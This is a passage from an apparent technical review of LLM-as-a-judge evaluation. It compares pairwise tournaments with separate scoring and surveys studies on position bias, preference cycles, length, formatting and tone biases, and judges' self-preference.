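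On the hardest problems in the same study, comparing programs took fewer judgments than scoring each one alone but was no more accurate. A round of 40 comparisons among 20 programs selected a working one for 23% of the problems. Scoring each program 14 times, for a total of 280 judgments, did so for 26%.

### Gains on code and mathematics

Singh and colleagues built their tournament, V1, because separate scores bunched together at the top of the scale. In the earlier example, 12 programs received full marks although only four programs were correct, so a random pick among the 12 would have been right at most a third of the time. On another problem, only one of 16 programs was correct. Scored alone, it received 8 out of 10 while a wrong program received 10, but it won the tournament.

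V1 gives more weight to lopsided wins. If answers i and j receive ratings r_i and r_j on its ten-point scale, the match has the weight

w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, τ)

where τ is a small minimum weight. An answer's score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose an answer wins one match by 9 to 3 and loses another by 5 to 6. The win has a weight of 0.67 and the loss 0.11, so its score is 86% instead of 50%. V1 uses its later matches for answers with similar scores, since those matches should tell it most about the ranking.

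With pools of 16 answers, the open model GPT-OSS-20B reached 73.3% accuracy on CodeContests programming problems using V1, up from 66.1% with separate scores. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the gain was 10 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own fixes for 300 real software issues, seeing only the issue description and the proposed changes. Comparison selected a working fix for 33.3% of the issues and separate scoring for 28.3%, a difference of 15 issues.

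V1 often makes more calls to the judge than a single round of scoring, but it also did better when both methods used the same total number of calls. With 64 calls per problem for writing and judging combined, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming benchmarks with comparisons and 33% with separate scores. The tournament in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* later outperformed V1 while using a similar amount of compute for verification.

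Buvanesh and colleagues gave separate scoring a stronger test by repeating it up to three times, and they gave V1 the same amount of compute. With pools of 128 programs from LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, the two methods reached a similar peak accuracy. But scores were more biased when the judge saw each answer alone than when it saw answers in random groups, so seeing answers together removed some errors that the judge would otherwise have repeated. Larger groups were not always better, since groups of eight increased the bias on LiveCodeBench. Some bias also remained when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored answers in groups.

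### When two answers are nearly equal

One way to reconcile these results is that comparison brings out real differences but also forces a choice between equally good answers, and style can then determine that choice. Landesberg's data fit the first half of this explanation, since GPT-5's comparisons were right 94.1% of the time when the reference labels were far apart but only 66.3% when they were close.

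Yagubyan's experiment fits the second half. Each of the 29 pairs contained two answers of similar quality, and on a ten-point scale the judges' average scores for the two differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The same judges still picked winners when they compared the answers, and on average about 14% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. For half the pairs, the figure was no more than 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, so the judges often had a stable preference that their scores barely showed. Without an independent measure of quality, we can't tell whether such a preference reflects a small real difference or a bias.

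The explanation is incomplete, however, because style can also outweigh a real difference in quality when that difference is small or easy to overlook. In the experiment with formatting rules, judges comparing answers side by side often chose the assertive answer even though it was worse. Each misleading pair in *The Comparative Trap* also had one answer that was better than the other. Forcing a choice helps when the judge would pick the better answer in such pairs more than half the time. GPT-4o did so on the misleading pairs, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did not.

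A judge's choices between equally wrong answers can affect which answer wins a round-robin. Suppose two of ten answers are correct, and the judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one 80% of the time. If one wrong answer sounds so confident that it always beats the other seven wrong ones, it averages 7.4 wins, while each correct answer averages 6.9. The confident answer usually has the better record, although it loses most of its matches against correct ones. If the judge instead split the matches between wrong answers evenly, the confident answer would average only 3.9 wins. In a knockout, a correct answer would still be the favorite in any match against the confident one.

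V1's weights could limit this effect, because a 6-to-5 win counts for little. But that works only if the judge gives similar ratings to answers of similar quality, and a judge that favors a confident tone may not. Allowing ties is not enough either, because the judges Tripathi and colleagues tested rarely declared one.

*FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge to give consistent verdicts whether it compares answers side by side or scores each one alone. Consistency alone would not show which format had been right. A judge could also become consistent if tone came to influence its separate scores as much as its comparisons.

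### Evidence on current judges

The judges most easily misled in these experiments are old or small models. Tripathi and colleagues excluded GPT models as judges because these models had written or edited the test answers, favored one position in the prompt, and did not provide the probabilities that the method required. The judges they used also gave verdicts without first writing out any reasoning.

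The strongest Llama judge in that study now looks weak. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and measured their agreement with the correct labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.28, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.84 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.88.

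Separate scoring has also improved. When Landesberg had five judges score answers to the same 500 prompts, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 18.6% of the possible gain and GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4%. Comparison has less to add when separate scoring already captures most of that gain.

Norman and colleagues gave every judge the same pairwise prompt, so their study can't show how side-by-side comparison differs from scoring each answer alone. They also turned off the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results may not hold for these models in normal use. The newer judges in Han and Kim's study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, also compared answers and did not score them alone.

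Three studies have tried both side-by-side comparison and scoring each answer alone with fairly recent models: GPT-5 on chatbot answers, GPT-5.2 on chess moves and Gemini 3.1 Pro on programs. They used ordinary samples, and none repeated the crucial test of making the worse answer more assertive and having the same judge both score it alone and compare it with the better one.

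## Order in the prompt and order in the bracket

A judge comparing two answers has to read one of them first. *Position bias* means that the verdict depends on this order, so swapping the answers changes the winner. Scoring each answer alone avoids the problem. Position bias is easy to detect without an answer key because swapping the answers cannot change which one is better, as Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*.

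### How often verdicts change

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges and described each judge with three measures. *Repetition stability* is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when given the same prompt several times. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders. *Preference fairness* gives the direction of the bias, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to 1 for one that always picks the second.

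On MT-Bench, GPT-4 had a repetition stability of 97% but a position consistency of 82%, so most of its reversals were not random. Claude 3 Haiku's position consistency was 57% on MT-Bench and 23% on software-development tasks, where it strongly favored the second answer.

Verdicts were more consistent when the answers differed more in quality, but part of this result follows from the method. Shi and colleagues estimated the quality gap from the judge's own win rates and counted every reversed verdict as a tie, so a judge that often reversed itself could not show a large gap. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) took the gaps from a public leaderboard instead and also found more consistent verdicts when the gap was large.

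Position bias matters most in the late rounds of a tournament, where strong answers meet and the gaps between them are usually small. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* adds a position term to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the first answer a bonus on top of its hidden score. For the small model Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, the estimated bonus is 1.08. With that bonus, an answer that leads by 3 points wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 87% when it comes second. An answer that leads by only 0.2 points wins 78% of the time when first and 29% when second.

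Newer judges still change some verdicts when the two answers are swapped. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve judges compare chatbot answers in seven languages on five criteria. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 87% of their verdicts after a swap, GPT-5 kept 83%, and Qwen2.5-7B kept 31%. These figures may be higher than in a tournament that forces a choice, because the judges could declare ties, and human annotators saw a tie in 95% of the safety comparisons.

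Zarei and colleagues forced judges to choose between two summaries of the same news article that had nearly equal lengths. Swapping the summaries changed the winner on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. Judges usually favored the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. A developer could therefore reverse a judge's position bias by moving the article within the prompt.

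The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons of summaries. It chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of these, and the first in both orders in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference for either place. A judge like this can still be inconsistent, since its reversals may go in both directions. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, Qwen3-32B favored neither place overall but kept only 68% of its verdicts when the order was swapped. All these judges are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026.

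### What each format does with the bias

Suppose a judge picks a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, the correct answer wins 75% of the time. Position bias then acts as noise that shrinks the better answer's lead without reversing it. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is true for a position bonus of any size, so the knockout guarantee still applies, although each match needs more verdicts.

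The order of the two answers has to be random for each verdict, not just for each match. Suppose the correct answer wins only 40% of the time when it comes second. If it comes second for every verdict in a match, it is more likely to lose a majority vote than a single verdict.

A bracket can also favor certain answers by accident, for example if the program always puts the lower-numbered answer first in the prompt. Suppose there are eight equally good answers and the judge picks whichever answer comes first 60% of the time. Answer 1 comes first in all three of its matches and wins the tournament 22% of the time. Answer 8 always comes second and wins 6% of the time. With a fair judge, each would win 12.5% of the time.

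The bias can have a larger effect in a sequential format, where the system keeps a current best answer and compares each new answer with it. This format suits a model that gives only the probability that one answer beats another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes such pairwise models alongside the usual kind, which scores each answer. A simple program would always put the current best answer first in the prompt, so a judge that prefers one position would favor or penalize that answer in every match.

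The table shows the effect for a pool of eight answers with only one correct. The correct answer wins 90% of its matches in the position the judge favors and 60% in the other. If the correct answer enters fourth, for example, it has to beat the current best and then, as the current best itself, beat four new answers. If the judge favors the current best, the chance of winning all five matches is 0.6 × 0.9⁴, or 39%.

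| When the correct answer enters | Judge favors the current best | Random order in each match | Judge favors the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48% | 13% | 3% |
| Second | 32% | 13% | 4% |
| Fourth | 39% | 24% | 12% |
| Eighth | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Average over all eight places | 45% | 34% | 28% |

Favoring the current best helps in this example because a correct answer usually plays more matches as the current best than as the challenger. It would also protect a convincing wrong answer that took the lead early. Randomizing the order in the prompt removes the effect of the judge's preference for one position, but late answers still have an advantage because they play fewer matches. In a knockout with random prompt order, the correct answer has to win three matches wherever it starts, so it has a 42% chance of winning.

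Shuffling the pool before a sequential tournament changes which answers enter late, but the current best still comes first in every match. The system has to randomize the order of the two answers within each match to turn position bias into noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its own comparisons, which always put the reference answer first, so any position preference would not average out and could shift the win rates.

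### Asking in both orders

The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, in separate prompts, once with answer A first and once with answer B first. If the same answer wins both times, it wins the match. If the verdicts disagree, a round-robin match can count as a tie, with half a win for each answer. A knockout match must have a winner, so it can be decided by a coin toss.

In the example with 90% and 60%, both verdicts are correct 54% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, assuming independent errors. They disagree in the remaining 42%, and the coin toss gives the correct answer in half of those cases. The total is 75%, the same as for one verdict in random order. The two rates are always equal, because tossing a coin between two conflicting verdicts amounts to choosing one of the two orders at random.

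A knockout that uses coin tosses therefore needs twice as many verdicts for the same average accuracy. With eight answers, a knockout needs 14 verdicts instead of seven, and a round-robin needs 56 instead of 28. The second verdict can show that a match is undecided, which allows the system to examine that match more closely. In a round-robin, half-wins also make the final records less noisy.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. When swapping the order of the answers changed the winner, the verdict from the original order was right 47% to 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When the winner stayed the same, the verdict was right only 60% to 69% of the time.

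Asking these judges again in the same order would not have settled the disputed matches. On 100 pairs, repeating the original prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge. If the judge reports probabilities, the system can average those from the two orders instead. For example, if the judge gives an answer a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when second, the average is 67.5%, which favors that answer even though the two verdicts disagree.

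Shaik and colleagues also tried to predict a reversal from the model's internal activations before asking for the second verdict. Given one pair that would reverse and one that would not, their predictor ranked the two correctly 62% to 85% of the time. A system could use these predictions to ask again only when a reversal is likely, but they did not measure the savings, and the method requires access to the model's activations.

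When a judge is very sensitive to order, asking it in both orders leaves few matches with a clear winner. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a Gemma model picked different winners in the two orders on 79% of pairs, so a knockout with this judge would decide about four matches in five by coin toss. Better judges have less to gain from being asked twice. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that asking in both orders and recording disagreements as ties improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 4.7 points. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and a Llama model were too small to distinguish from chance. For Claude Sonnet 4, 33% of pairs were ties.

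Letting the judge declare a tie does not reliably help either. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to their basic prompt, verdicts became less consistent in six of eight settings. Consistency improved when the judge also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them on a single criterion, such as coherence. But the judge then mostly declared ties, which is a problem for a tournament that has to select one answer. As a result, the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, compared with 37% to 73% when the judge wrote the analysis but could not declare a tie.

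Asking the judge to compare two answers in both orders can remove only the effect of position. Let D be answer A's lead over answer B in the judge's hidden score, and let κ be the bonus for coming first. The judge's preference for A is D + κ when A comes first and D − κ when A comes second, so averaging the two leaves D. But D still includes any bonus for length, tone or style, because these features are the same in either order.

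### When preferences form a cycle

Verdicts that stay the same when the two answers swap places in the prompt can still form a cycle. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the three enter a knockout with a fourth answer, D, that loses to all of them. If A meets D in the first round, B beats C in the other match and A beats B in the final. If B meets D, C beats A and then loses to B. If C meets D, A beats B and then loses to C. Whichever answer meets D in the first round wins the tournament, so the draw determines the winner, even if the judge gives more verdicts per match.

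Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles when two older models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, judged chatbot answers. For groups of three chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were similarly good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, not far below the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

Position bias caused some of these cycles. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over both orders reduced its cycles by 17% to 44% compared with using one random order. But cycles also occurred when all three of its preferences stayed the same after the order of the answers was reversed. Having the judge reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both.

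The rate of cycles differs between judges and tasks. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of tests with GPT-4o and 15.3% with Gemini 2.5. Zarei and colleagues found them in at most 1.7% of groups of three summaries, but they counted only groups in which all three verdicts stayed the same when the summaries in each pair swapped places. That left 117 to 365 of the 800 groups, depending on the judge and the prompt.

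Even when few groups of three answers form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), many pools can contain one, because eight answers contain 56 such groups and 16 answers contain 560. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups were cyclic, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle.

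A cycle among weak answers may not affect the winner. The draw matters more when no answer beats all the others (there is no Condorcet winner). In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from one model and had Qwen3-14B compare them in both orders. Once the pool was large enough, the judge's comparisons often produced no Condorcet winner. Judging each item on a checklist separately made this less common but did not eliminate it.

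*Seeding* means arranging the bracket by an earlier estimate of quality, usually so that the strongest answers cannot meet until late. It can also determine which answer wins when the judge's preferences form a cycle. In the example with four answers, the top seed would normally meet the weakest answer, D, and would therefore win. If the seeds came from separate scores, the scorer's bias would determine which of the three won. Guan and Du check both seeding and transitivity, the absence of cycles, in their tournaments. A simple test is to rerun the bracket with a different draw and see whether the winner changes.

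Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin, in which the draw has no effect. They used it to rank 20 chatbots, and the result agreed slightly better with human rankings than a ranking made by comparing every chatbot with one fixed opponent. When they changed the fixed opponent, only 61% of the chatbots kept the same rank on average. Their test combined results from many instructions, but a tournament selects an answer to one question. In the example with four answers, a round-robin gives A, B and C two wins each, so a tie-break has to choose among them.

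## Length, formatting and confident tone

Although an answer's position in the prompt can change between matches, its length, formatting and tone stay the same. A judge biased toward one of these features favors the same answers in every round, so even a weak bias can decide which answer wins the tournament.

### How a small preference compounds

Suppose all the answers in a pool are equally good, 20% of them are long, and the judge picks the long answer in 60% of matches between a long and a short one. In a knockout, the share of long answers then changes each round by the same formula as the share of correct answers, p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)w, where p is the current share and w is the chance that a long answer beats a short one. With w = 0.6, the share rises from 20% to 44% over six rounds, so a long answer wins a pool of 64 44% of the time. With w = 0.7, it wins 72% of the time. A large round-robin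 favors long answers even more. At w = 0.6, long answers win 58% of their matches on average and short ones 48%, so a long answer almost always has the best record.

Repeating each match and taking the majority vote can make length bias worse. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) treats judge noise as random flips of an underlying preference. If that preference favors the long answer in 70% of pairs but the judge flips a quarter of its verdicts, it picks the long answer only 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). Majority votes remove the flips and move the tournament from the 44% case toward the 72% case.

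When answers differ in quality, the damage from length bias depends on its size. In the Bradley–Terry model, if a long answer beats an equally good short one 70% of the time, its length adds 0.85 to its hidden score. With that bonus, a correct short answer that would beat a wrong short one 80% of the time still beats a wrong long one 63% of the time. It would lose more often than it wins only if the bonus exceeded 1.39.

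### Length

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* measured length bias in fifteen judges, using answers of known quality. Each answer made statements about one factual question, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half the answers contained authoritative-sounding elaboration that added no content. Every pool held 30 answers, five of them fully correct, and each judge compared every pair in both orders. The table shows the estimated bonus for elaboration and the share of the five correct answers that reached the top five. The correction treats any part of the hidden score that correlates with elaboration as bias.

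| Judge | Estimated bonus | Correct answers in top five | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 1.45 | 64% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

The paper concludes that length bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. But the frontier results rest on only one to three pools per judge, and a perfect ranking shows only that differences in quality outweighed any bonus for length. If the estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.6's bonus is accurate, an elaborated answer would still have a 61% chance of beating an equally good plain one. The estimates depend on the method's assumptions, so they are better for comparing judges than as absolute values.

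Finding one good answer was much easier than finding all five. Across the five cheap judges with a strong bias, the top-ranked answer was fully correct 97% of the time even without the correction. Elaboration was independent of quality in these pools, so some of the correct answers were usually elaborated too and had both advantages. A pool whose only correct answer is terse would be a harder test.

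Judges seem to reward apparent substance more than length. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, but it penalized obvious filler.

The direction of the bias also varies between judges. Soumik's 2026 study, *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, almost three times as long but with no new facts. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Three judges preferred the longer answers: Llama 3.3 70B (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24). GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answers (−0.12). All five could recognize useful length. They chose a complete answer over a version cut to about 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of cases.

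Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Both results can be right, because ordinary pairs also differ in quality, which can hide a length preference that appears clearly only between equally good answers. Soumik's pairs are closer to those in the late rounds of a tournament. Norman and colleagues also used only one judging prompt, and they limit their conclusion to it.

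Length bias also occurs in scalar reward models, which score each answer separately. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested such models on grade-school mathematics problems. One 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI picked the correct solution 81% of the time when that solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose. An older DeBERTa model had the opposite bias, picking the correct solution 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was verbose.

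### Formatting

Soumik found a stronger bias for formatting than for length. He compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. On the same scale as before, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

If a coin toss decides ties, a score of 0.68 means that the formatted answer wins 84% of matches. If 20% of the answers in an equally good pool were in markdown, one of them would win a 16-answer tournament 78% of the time and a 64-answer tournament 96% of the time.

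Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so this preference may not be entirely a mistake. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap between that rate and the judges' is large for most judges.

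People also showed a modest preference for formatting in a much larger set of votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 comparisons from a French website where users choose between chatbots. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the chatbot and other formatting. Between two otherwise equal answers, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. Headings, lists and emoji had smaller associations with votes. Users saw the answers as the chatbots wrote them, so part of the association with bold text may come from other qualities of the answers.

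### Confident tone

Research on confident wording began with *epistemic markers*, which are phrases that state certainty or doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added them to pairs of correct and incorrect answers. In one pair, the correct answer begins "I'm not sure" and names 53 as the first prime number above 50, while the wrong answer names 51 "with a high degree of certainty". The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer, averaged over both answer orders.

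| Judge | Neither has a marker | Correct one doubtful, wrong one certain | Correct one doubtful, wrong one plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 75.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% |

With Llama 3 8B as judge, a correct answer that expresses doubt would lose most of its matches against wrong answers worded plainly, so the knockout guarantee would fail. GPT-4o was much less affected. Adding phrases of certainty didn't help, since the judges preferred plain wording to expressions of either doubt or certainty. People who judged single answers against a reference answer showed almost no effect, with an accuracy of 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on answers that expressed doubt.

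More recent judges still tend to prefer confident writing to hedged writing. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (*Style over Substance?*, 2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 research papers. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words and the confident ones 0.8. Six language models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. The figures were 20% and 8% for GPT-5.5, and 36% and 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The three open models also favored the confident versions.

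The effect could change acceptance decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 21.0% of the papers above the acceptance threshold only in their confident version, and 2.8% only in their hedged version. If these ratings decided matches between the two versions, with ties broken by coin toss, the confident version would win 67% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and 56% with GPT-5.5.

Further edits to the papers suggest that hedges lower reviewers' ratings more than emphasizing certainty raises them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings given by all three models in this test. Removing words that emphasize certainty had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits the older finding that judges prefer plain wording to explicit certainty.

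It is hard to vary hedging without changing the meaning, because hedging a claim weakens it. An automatic check of factual consistency with the original scored the hedged papers 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Ignoring hedges and emphatic words raised the hedged papers' score to 0.935. So some of the reviewers' preference may reflect small changes in content.

The reviewers saw one version at a time. Tripathi and colleagues found that tone affected verdicts much more in side-by-side comparisons, but they tested older judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers more assertive and found that the effect depended on the judging prompt. The chance that the judge favored that answer changed by at most 0.02 under the most resistant prompt, by 0.04 to 0.11 under the basic one, and by 0.08 to 0.14 under one whose criteria rewarded qualities such as fluency and authority.

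Hedging may also be informative. If a model hedges mainly when its answer is wrong, a judge that avoids hedged answers will often choose correctly. Length may be informative too, since a correct solution may need more steps than a wrong one.

### Instructions, length limits and length-controlled win rates

The simplest correction is to instruct the judge to ignore length, formatting or tone. Soumik recommends this for formatting but did not test it on its own. He tested step-by-step reasoning, which lowered formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. When he combined it with a scoring rubric and presented the answers in both orders, Claude's bias was 0.73, slightly higher than with no correction. In the 2024 study of epistemic markers, several prompt changes reduced the bias but did not remove it.

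A rubric can name a criterion, but the judge still determines how much it counts. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed in about 86% of cases on which answer had more of a given attribute. The judges often differed in how much weight they gave each attribute.

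A system can instead make the answers more alike before judging. When Zarei and colleagues did not control length, the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons. They then gave each summary a word limit of 10% of its article's length, counted the words with a program, and had the model revise until it came close. Asking for a word count was not enough, because only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, landed within a tenth of the target. With the limits enforced, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and winners were on average only about one word longer than losers. Strict limits are less suitable for mathematics, where they could remove necessary steps. Converting every answer to plain text is simpler and removes most formatting differences.

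*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) corrects for answer length after judging. AlpacaEval compares a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline. One GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. The paper models the verdicts using the chatbot's overall quality, the difference in length between the answers, and the difficulty of the prompt, then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

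This works because each chatbot writes hundreds of answers of different lengths, and the model assigns the chatbot a single overall quality. The method still assumes that a chatbot's longer answers are not better for some other reason. In a tournament on one question, however, each answer has its own quality and only one length.

### Why verdicts alone cannot reveal the bias

If a long answer beats a short one 60% of the time, it leads by 0.41 on the hidden score. The two could be equally good, with a length bonus of 0.41. The long answer could also be better by 0.41 with no bonus, or worse by 0.59 with a bonus of 1. All three explanations predict the same verdicts.

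More answers do not help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the chance of a beating b depends on

(θ_a − θ_b) + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, c is the length bonus, and κ is again the bonus for coming first. Raising the quality of every long answer by any amount δ and lowering c by the same amount leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. In a match between two long answers, both qualities rise by δ, so the difference stays the same. Nothing changes between two short answers. In a mixed match, the long answer gains δ in quality and loses δ in bonus. Statisticians therefore say that c is *not identified*, meaning that no number of verdicts can determine it.

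The position bonus κ does not have this problem because the judge can see the same two answers in both orders, whereas the length of each answer is fixed.

The researchers confirmed the result on 48 pools of real verdicts. They fixed the length bonus at different values, refitted the qualities each time, and measured how well the model fit the verdicts. The fit was identical for every value, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

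A statistical program can still return an estimate if it makes an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated across the pool. It then measures how much the hidden score tends to rise with length, attributes that rise to bias, and subtracts most of it. If longer answers are in fact better, the program subtracts real quality.

In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length grew, and it became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setting. In real data from SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, people also tended to rate longer summaries higher, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On one misleading subset of LLMBar, where the longer answer is usually worse, correcting for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%.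 That correction was learned from human labels, so the result shows that the bias can be removed with outside information but not that the judge's verdicts alone are enough.

### Adding the missing information

One of the paper's two proposed solutions is to test the length correction against a few trusted labels, from people or a stronger judge. The system ranks the answers with and without the correction, and uses it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected one.

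The researchers simulated 6,000 such decisions for each number of labels. With five labeled pairs, the test wrongly switched the correction on twice, and with ten or more it never did. These decisions came from only 60 pools, so the true error rate per pool could still be as high as 6%. The test also often left the correction off in pools where length was misleading, switching it on in 34% of them with ten labels and 59% with 40. Forty labels cover about 9% of the pairs in a pool of 30 and cost roughly ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts, though the cost falls if many tournaments reuse the same pool.

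The other solution is to write each answer in both a terse and a verbose version. The two versions have the same quality, so θ cancels out when the judge compares them, and the verdict depends only on c and κ. Asking in both orders separates c from κ. With this design, the verdicts pointed to a definite length bonus in every pool, and larger pools made the estimate more precise. A developer could measure a judge's bonus on sample questions and subtract it in later tournaments, as long as the rewriting doesn't change quality and the bonus is similar across questions.

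Where many labeled examples exist, a system can learn the right weights from them. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons on the 87 attributes and refit the attributes' weights to reference labels. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The weights need refitting for each kind of task. Preferred answers tended to be more verbose in Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, but less verbose in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark for choosing among sampled answers.

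## A judge's preference for its own style

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor answers from itself or a similar model more than their quality warrants. A program can count an answer's words and strip its formatting, but it cannot easily remove a resemblance to the judge's own writing. The effect of self-preference on a tournament depends on which models wrote the answers.

When several models contribute to the pool, the judge may favor its own answers or those of its *family*, meaning related models from the same developer. This bias gives those answers a bonus, just as a bias toward length gives long answers one. When one model both writes the whole pool and judges it, as in V1 and OpenDeepThink, every answer gets the same bonus, so it cancels out in each match. However, the judge can repeat the mistakes it made as the writer. If the model has learned the wrong year for a treaty,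 it will put that year in many of its answers and then check them against the same wrong year.

### Recognition, predictability and agreement

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles and compared the summaries, and all three favored their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of other writers with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it favored them. The researchers also labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary falsely labeled as theirs on one of the two sets of articles, but the labels made no clear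 difference on the other.

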